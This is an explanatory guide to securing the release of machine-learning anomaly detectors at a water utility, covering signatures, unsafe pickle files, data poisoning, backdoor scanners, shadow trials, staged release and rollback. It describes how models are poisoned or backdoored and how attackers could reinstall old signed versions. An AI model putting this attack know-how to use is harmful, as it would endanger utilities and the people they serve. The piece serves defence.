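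A signature can remain valid after a version is no longer safe to use. In the earlier example, the May, June and July detectors were trained on falsified readings, but their signatures are still valid, so an attacker could reinstall the May version and it would pass the signature check. Kliukovkin suggests checking the model's name and version as well as the signer, but leaves open how to ensure that a version is recent enough. The company could give the control-room computer a signed list of permitted versions, maintained by whoever approves releases. Unlike a rule that always requires the newest version, a list would let the company deliberately return to the March detector.

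A file can also change after it is checked. The KServe design verifies the files once, before the model server starts, and if only the server restarts, it reuses them without a new check. The water company can avoid this by verifying the package every time it loads the detector.

### Checking large models quickly

Frequent checks are more of a burden when the model is large. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report in *Sentry* that hashing a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, about 8.6 GB, took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. At that rate, a 5 MB detector would take about 0.015 seconds, so the water company has no reason to skip the check.

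Sentry moves the hashing to the graphics processor. In ordinary hashing, each step has to wait for the one before. Sentry instead divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes many of them at once. It then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one value remains.

The fastest version was 11 to 269 times as fast as the ordinary processor, with the largest gain on a hash function called SHA-3. Gains were smaller with the more common SHA-256, ranging from 1.1 to 30 times across all versions, because modern processors have special instructions for it. The fastest version needed only 54 MB of extra memory for the 8.6 GB model. A simpler version, which first copied the weights into one place, needed extra memory equal to the size of the model.

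Sentry checks the weights after they reach GPU memory, so it can detect a change made on disk after an earlier check. But it currently supports only NVIDIA hardware. Its model check also covers only the weights, so a detector's scaling and threshold files would still need an ordinary check.

### Files that can run code on loading

Checking the model in the graphics processor's memory is too late if the file is a pickle, because loading a pickle can run harmful code. Its instructions for rebuilding Python objects can call other functions. The control-room computer must therefore verify the signature before opening the file. This check doesn't help if an intruder inserted the code before the release service signed the package. The Coalition for Secure AI gives a ban on pickle files as an example of a rule that recipients might enforce in addition to checking signatures.

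Safetensors is a safer format for a neural network's weights because it stores only names, dimensions and raw numbers, which a program can read without running any code from the file. The ONNX format describes a model as a series of standard mathematical operations, so it can also store some detectors that are not neural networks. A model with custom operations may still need extra code, which belongs in the signed package.

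The scaling file is easy to overlook. Python developers often save the whole scaling object as a pickle, although it may hold only two numbers per sensor. For a plant with 51 sensors, that is 102 numbers, which the company could store in a plain text file. If a supplier delivers only pickles, the company can convert them on an isolated machine that holds no signing keys, then test the converted detector before signing it.

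### A valid signature on a poisoned model

A valid signature on a poisoned model proves only who signed it and that nobody has changed it since.

The Coalition for Secure AI therefore suggests that developers also sign claims about a model's properties, such as its score on a particular test. The water company could sign a statement that the package with a given hash detected all 40 attacks in the frozen reference set, and the control-room computer could refuse any package without such a statement. This would stop anyone from attaching another version's test report to the package, but the statement would be only as reliable as the tests it was based on.

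## Combining the checks into a release decision

A matching hash, a clean scan and a successful replay are each evidence about a different property of a candidate model, and somebody has to combine them into one release decision. Two recent publications describe whole pipelines that end in such a decision, although neither deals specifically with detectors like the water company's.

### Two designs for a whole pipeline

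*SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds security tasks to machine learning operations (MLOps), the work of training, releasing and monitoring models, and divides the work among eight roles. A business stakeholder sets security policy and a solution architect designs the system. A data engineer prepares the data, a data scientist trains and validates the model, and a software engineer writes the surrounding code. A DevOps engineer automates building and release, an MLOps engineer coordinates the others and runs the model in production, and a SecMLOps engineer tests security and leads the response to incidents.

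The process has four stages: research and planning, design, development and deployment. Several of its rules affect releases:

- The team keeps a "golden dataset" of verified clean samples, equal to at least 10% of the training data. If new data deviate too far from it, the pipeline quarantines them until the data engineer and the SecMLOps engineer have reviewed them.
- A model must keep at least 80% of its normal performance under specified attacks.
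- The data scientist and the SecMLOps engineer must both approve every version.
- Deployment proceeds in stages, with a performance check at each one, and the team can return immediately to the last verified version.

Zhang and colleagues applied the framework to a model that detects pedestrians for self-driving cars, using 2,975 training images and 500 validation images from German cities. They measured the miss rate, averaged over several permitted levels of false detections:

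| Condition | Miss rate without defences | Miss rate with defences |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 9.9% | 11.4% |
| 10% of training labels poisoned | 21.7% | 12.8% |
| Live images altered (one standard method) | 35.6% | 14.9% |
| Both attacks together | 46.2% | 17.6% |

The defences also raised the time per image from 39 to 47 milliseconds. Whether they are worth using depends on how likely an attack is. They raise the miss rate by 1.5 percentage points on clean data and lower it by 8.9 points under poisoning. If every miss counts the same and poisoning is the only threat, they reduce expected misses only when the chance of poisoning this heavy exceeds about 14% (1.5/(1.5 + 8.9)). The risk that attackers will alter live images makes the case for the defences much stronger.

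The "defences" in this table are four training techniques, such as adding altered images to the training data. The experiment did not test the roles, the double approval, the golden dataset or the staged deployment, so it does not show how many poisoned models they would stop. The 80% rule would also pass a model whose detection rate fell from its normal 90% of pedestrians to 72%, even though its misses would have risen from 10% to 28%. A security product needs a pass mark that limits missed attacks directly.

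OpenSSF's *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)*, a white paper from August 2025, divides the life cycle into nine stages, from planning to monitoring. For each stage it lists the likely threats, some open-source tools and the people involved, who always include a security engineer. Before a training pipeline goes into use, the person responsible for its security testing signs it. The team also signs a reference model from the experimental stage, and given the same inputs, the automated pipeline must produce models that behave similarly.

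OpenSSF warns about poisoned validation data and about monitoring models that retrain on an attacker's events, both of which came up with the water company's detector. It also notes that frequent retraining leaves little time for manual review, and recommends automated validation, version control and rollback. To stop people from misreporting test results, it suggests running the evaluation in a sealed part of a processor that signs the model, dataset and score together.

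The white paper contains no experiments. Neither publication tests its design on a poisoned anomaly detector or intrusion classifier, so the water company would have to choose its own pass marks.

### One release, step by step

Suppose the company has trained a candidate in October to replace its September detector. A data scientist trains the candidate, a plant engineer vouches for the readings, a security engineer keeps the reference set and runs the tests, and the control-room manager approves the release. The company wrote down the pass marks below before training started. They are invented for this example, but a real company should also write down its own before training.

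| Step | Evidence | Pass mark | Who decides | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Admit the data | Hashes, source log, weekly manual measurements of tank levels | All hashes match; sensor and manual levels agree within 20 mm | Plant engineer | Leave the export out and inspect the sensor |
| 2. Trace the build | Signed records from export to package | No gaps in the chain | Release service, automatically | Rebuild from the recorded inputs |
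| 3. Replay attacks | Scores on the frozen reference set | All 300 attacks raise an alert | Security engineer | Reject and look for the cause |
| 4. Sweep false offsets | Smallest offset detected for each sensor | At most 0.30 of the normal range (first approved version: 0.25) | Security engineer | Reject, unless a verified change in the plant explains the difference |
| 5. Replay normal readings | Alerts on 60 days of trusted recordings | At most 120 alerts, or two a day | Control-room manager | Retrain, or change the threshold and repeat steps 3 to 5 |
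| 6. Look for hidden triggers | Scans and tests of individual features | No unexplained flags | Security engineer | Run a second, different test, then investigate |
| 7. Approve a trial | Full report, including failed attempts | Steps 1 to 6 passed | Control-room manager | Return the candidate with written reasons |
| 8. Run beside the current detector | Alerts from both over 14 days | At most 28 alerts from the candidate; every disagreement explained | Control-room manager | Keep the September version |
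| 9. Release in stages | Alerts, daily test attacks, signature checks | No rollback condition met | Control-room manager | Roll back |

The quick, exact checks come first. If step 2 shows that the hash chain is broken, nobody can be sure which data produced the candidate, and running the later tests would be a waste of effort. The release service assembles the whole package before step 3, so the tests cover the threshold, the scaling values and any converted weights as well as the original network. After step 7, the service signs the package together with the test results, and the control-room computer checks the signature every time it loads the package.

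AWS's *MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats* similarly advises customers to compare each new model with previous versions on consistent test data, but it doesn't specify which versions. Step 4 uses the first approved version because a comparison with the September version alone could miss a gradual change.

Step 6 carries less weight for this detector than it would for an intrusion classifier, because researchers have developed most scanners and trigger tests for classifiers. A flag therefore leads to an investigation rather than automatic rejection.

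### Separating training from approval

The data scientist has no vote in the table. Under the rule from Zhang and colleagues, the data scientist is one of two approvers, so only the SecMLOps engineer's judgement is independent. That rule still prevents a data scientist from releasing a poisoned model alone. Removing the vote also means that data scientists don't judge their own work, and it loses nothing as long as they can still explain the results.

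Separating duties depends more on access rights than on job titles. The data scientist should not be able to edit the reference set, change the pass marks or use the signing key, and the security engineer should not be able to change the training pipeline. An insider would then need a colleague's help or password to both poison a detector and hide the evidence.

A control-room manager who receives a one-line message that the tests have passed will probably approve the release every month without scrutiny. The report should instead show how the scores have changed since the first approved version and list any exceptions. The manager should not relax a pass mark for a candidate that narrowly misses it. Any new mark should apply from the next release, after somebody has recorded the reason for the change.

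### How much a flag tells the company

Step 6 illustrates why even a fairly accurate scanner cannot decide a release by itself. Suppose a model hub scans 1,000 candidates, ten of them poisoned. The scanner catches 90% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones:

| | Poisoned | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| Passed | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

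Only 9 of the 108 flagged models, or about 8%, are poisoned. Most flags are false because 10% of the 990 sound models is far more than 90% of the ten poisoned ones. A flag still raises the chance that a model is poisoned from 1% to about 8%, and a pass lowers it to about 0.1%. If the hub deleted every flagged model, it would lose 99 sound ones and still publish one poisoned one.

The hub could run a second scanner on the 108 flagged models. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would flag about 18 of them, of which about eight would be poisoned. But it would clear about one of the nine poisoned models that the first scanner caught. The scanners may also make the same mistakes, for instance if both flag accidental shortcuts as backdoors, and then the second scan would remove fewer false flags.

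The water company is in an easier position because it tests about 12 candidates a year. At a false-flag rate of 10%, it would expect roughly one false flag a year and could investigate each one properly. The chance that a flag is correct also depends on what else the company knows. If it has just found an intruder on the training server and puts the chance of poisoning at 20%, the same flag would be correct about 69% of the time (180 of 260 flags per 1,000 such cases).

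### How much 300 successful tests prove

Suppose the candidate's true miss rate is p. The chance that it detects all of n independent attacks is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

A detector that misses 1% of attacks would pass all 300 tests with probability 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049. After 300 tests without a miss, the company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. For n tests without a miss, the upper limit is approximately 3/n.

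The reference set in the earlier sample record had only 40 attacks. Detecting all 40 shows only that the miss rate is below about 7%, so for this example the company has added 260 attacks, for a total of 300. It also runs the first approved version on the new attacks so that the comparison covers them. If the rule allowed one miss, the company would need about 475 attacks to show a miss rate below 1%.

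The limit assumes that the 300 tests are independent. If the company makes them by scaling each of 30 recorded attacks to ten sizes, a detector that misses an attack at one size will probably miss it at several others. In the worst case, the set amounts to only 30 independent tests, and the limit rises to about 10%.

Repeated attempts weaken the result too. Suppose a faulty pipeline produces candidates that each miss 1% of attacks, though not the same attacks. If the data scientist trains ten of them with different random seeds, the chance that at least one passes all 300 tests is about 40% (1 − 0.951¹⁰). The approver would see a perfect score and have no reason to doubt it, so the report in step 7 has to include failed attempts.

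The 1% limit also applies only to attacks like those in the reference set. It would describe the real risk if attackers chose their methods at random from that set, but an adversary who has planted a trigger will use it, and even 3,000 ordinary tests would not reveal the trigger.

### Running the candidate beside the current detector

In step 8, the candidate receives the same live readings as the September detector, but its alerts go only to a log. This is usually called shadow deployment. According to *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026), it is usually the first step in deployment because the team can observe the model under real conditions without affecting production. *SECUREVENT* (2026), on monitoring systems that exchange messages about events, recommends comparing the logged alerts with incident tickets before letting the model trigger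 any action.

Some evidence suggests that shadow running catches faults that offline tests miss. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) reports an experiment on updates to robots' software components in which 60% of the detections of faulty updates came from isolated tests and the other 40% from shadow running. *Harbormaster* (Sharma, 2026) describes a system for finding suspicious ship movements that requires a candidate model to pass a test on held-out data and then a shadow comparison. The robot experiment did not involve detectors, though, and Sharma tried these steps only in synthetic drills, without promoting a trained model into live use.

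A longer trial is more reliable. Suppose the limit is two false alarms a day and the candidate really averages four, at random times. It would have about a one in ten chance of staying within the limit of four false alarms over two days, but would almost never stay within the limit of 28 over 14 days.

Shadow running measures missed attacks much less well, because a fortnight at the plant will probably contain no attack. The company can partly compensate by adding false offsets to the candidate's copy of the live readings. This does not disturb the control room, because the candidate's alerts go only to a log.

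The alerts on which the two detectors disagree deserve more attention than the totals. Suppose the September version raises 12 alerts in the fortnight and the October candidate raises 15, with ten in common. The company first investigates the two that only the September version raised, because it would lose such alerts by switching. One coincides with a recorded valve repair. The other came during an overnight filter cleaning, and when an operator measures the tank by hand during the next cleaning, the level is 300 mm below the sensor's reading.

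The control-room manager therefore rejects the candidate. Step 1 missed the false readings because the weekly measurements were taken during the day. Steps 3 and 4 missed the problem because the reference recordings contained no filter cleaning. The plant engineer removes the sensor's doubtful readings from the training data, the security engineer adds cleaning periods to the reference set, and the next candidate starts again at step 1.

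If the attacker had worked more slowly, the September version might already have classified the false readings as normal, and the two detectors' results would have matched. The company should therefore run the first approved version in the shadow log as well. It may raise many alerts because the plant has changed since then, but a small autoencoder takes little compute to run, and somebody can review its alerts in batches.

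### Releasing in stages

Many online services next use a canary release, which sends a small share of traffic to the new model and increases that share if the results are good. An intrusion classifier can work this way, although at a 5% share it would process only about one in twenty attacks. The tank detector can't, because it needs all the plant's readings together.

The company can instead give the new version authority to raise alerts in stages. In the first week, both versions may raise alerts in the control room. The new version cannot remove alerts raised by the old one, so the company loses no protection while it gains experience with the new version. False alarms may rise to the sum of the two rates, or about two a day if each version averages one. In the second week, only the new version raises alerts in the control room, while the old one keeps running and its alerts are logged.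 The company retires the old version only after that second week.

The same idea applies if the detector can act by itself, such as by closing a valve. *SECUREVENT* recommends tying the response to the model's confidence, so that weak signals only inform operators and strong ones can trigger blocking. A new version should start with alerts only, even if its predecessor was allowed to do more.

### Rolling back to the right version

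The release plan should state the conditions for a rollback. For the water company, these could include more than four alerts a day on two consecutive days without an incident, one missed test attack, or manual measurements that contradict a sensor's readings in the training data. With the conditions agreed in advance, the night shift doesn't have to debate whether a problem is serious enough to roll back.

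A rollback has to restore more than the weights. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) recommends treating the model, the definitions of its inputs and their transformations as one unit. If the company restored September's network but kept October's scaling values, it would create a third detector that nobody had tested. The company can avoid this by keeping the complete signed package for each version.

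If October's detector only raises too many false alarms, September's is the natural replacement. But after suspected poisoning, September's may be poisoned too, so the company needs the provenance records to find the last clean version.

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar distinction into an automatic policy for models whose data change over time. After a rollback caused by corrupted data, the system blocks retraining until the corruption clears or a long time limit expires, and nobody can override the block. After a rollback caused by poor performance, it also pauses retraining but allows an emergency override if the situation becomes severe. The first rule suits suspected poisoning because retraining immediately on the same readings would probably recreate the fault. However, the company should replace the time limit with an inspection,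 since an attacker can wait for the limit to expire.

The company still needs some protection while it looks for a clean version. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping a "safe mode" model ready that gives up some performance for security. Fixed physical rules would also help. Sharma's system first checks each ship's position report to see whether the ship could have travelled that fast. A water plant could similarly raise an alarm if a tank's reported level rises faster than its pumps can fill it. Such rules will miss subtle attacks, but no training data can shift them.

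### When the plant cannot wait

The most practical objection to this gate is that it delays retraining when the company needs it most. Suppose the plant replaces a pump and the current detector starts raising ten extra false alarms a day. If each takes 15 minutes to check, staff will spend 35 hours on them during a 14-day trial. The operators may also stop taking alerts seriously, which would leave the plant with little protection even if the detector is sound.

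Measurements by Sadeghian and colleagues support the objection. They tested their policy on 13 data streams, eight real and five partly artificial. Every retrained model had to pass a two-stage canary before full release. When retraining required few resources, removing the canary, and with it the possibility of rollback, improved the overall result on 11 of the 13 streams. They had designed one stream to show the value of rollback after data corruption. The policy did roll back on that stream, but policies that simply retrained scored higher.

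However, "cheap" here means one retraining costs as much as one wrong prediction. When retraining cost more, the policy beat three simpler ones on four streams, within certain ranges of cost. The score counts every wrong prediction equally, but one missed attack on a water plant can do far more harm than a thousand false alarms. The streams also contained only ordinary drift and faults, with no adversary who benefits from each unchecked update. The study is therefore good evidence that a gate can cost more than it saves for an ordinary prediction service, but much weaker evidence about a security detector.

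At $60 an hour, the 35 hours cost the water company $2,100. If a successful hidden attack would cost $1 million, a rough calculation suggests the trial is worth the delay if it lowers the probability of such an attack by more than 0.21 percentage points, or about 1 in 480. Nobody can measure that probability precisely, but a company that has seen no sign of intrusion might reasonably judge it too low to justify a two-week delay every month.

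The best reply to the objection is that the company can adjust the checks to the size of the change, without letting any retrained model bypass the gate:

| Kind of release | Automatic checks (hashes, replays, sweeps) | Trial beside the current detector | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine retraining, small change | All | 3 days | Control-room manager reviews exceptions and disagreements |
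| New sensor, new design, changed threshold or large change | All | 14 days | Full review |
| Emergency after a change in the plant | All | 1 day | Manager and security engineer both approve; full review within 14 days |

The length of the trial and the amount of human work vary between rows, but the automatic checks stay the same because they need only computer time. An emergency release should expire after 14 days unless the full review has finished, so that temporary approvals don't become permanent.

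"Small" has to mean small compared with the last fully reviewed version, not the previous month's. Otherwise gradual poisoning would get the lightest review every time. The company should also require a full review at least every three months, however little the measurements have changed. A three-day trial provides only weak evidence about false alarms, but this is acceptable for routine releases because the staged release continues to measure them.

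### What a small operator can afford

The burden is greatest for small companies. OpenSSF says the main obstacles include a shortage of people who understand both machine learning and security, and resistance to the extra process. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that eight roles may overwhelm a small organisation, and that merging them may weaken the separation of duties.

If a full review takes two working days, monthly full reviews take 24 days a year. Four full reviews and eight routine ones of half a day each would take 12. Building the reference set is additional work and could easily take several weeks the first time. Retraining every three months instead of every month would need only four full reviews, or eight days. It would also give an attacker who poisons the model gradually fewer retraining rounds to exploit, but the detector would adapt more slowly when the plant changes.

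A company with two technical employees can still separate training from approval. One trains the detector, and the other holds the reference set and approves the release. If only one person has the necessary skills, the company could pay a contractor to run the tests or exchange reviews with a neighbouring utility. An outside reviewer needs the test results and alert logs, but not necessarily the plant's full readings.

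A company that buys its detector can ask the vendor to do most of the technical steps and provide the evidence. The company should maintain its own set of test attacks and hide it from the vendor, who could otherwise tune the detector to pass. Maintaining that set, checking hashes, storing a copy of the last good package and getting a second person's approval would probably take a few days a year. A small operator should set up these measures before paying for a scanner, because they work on any detector and interpreting their results takes little specialist knowledge.
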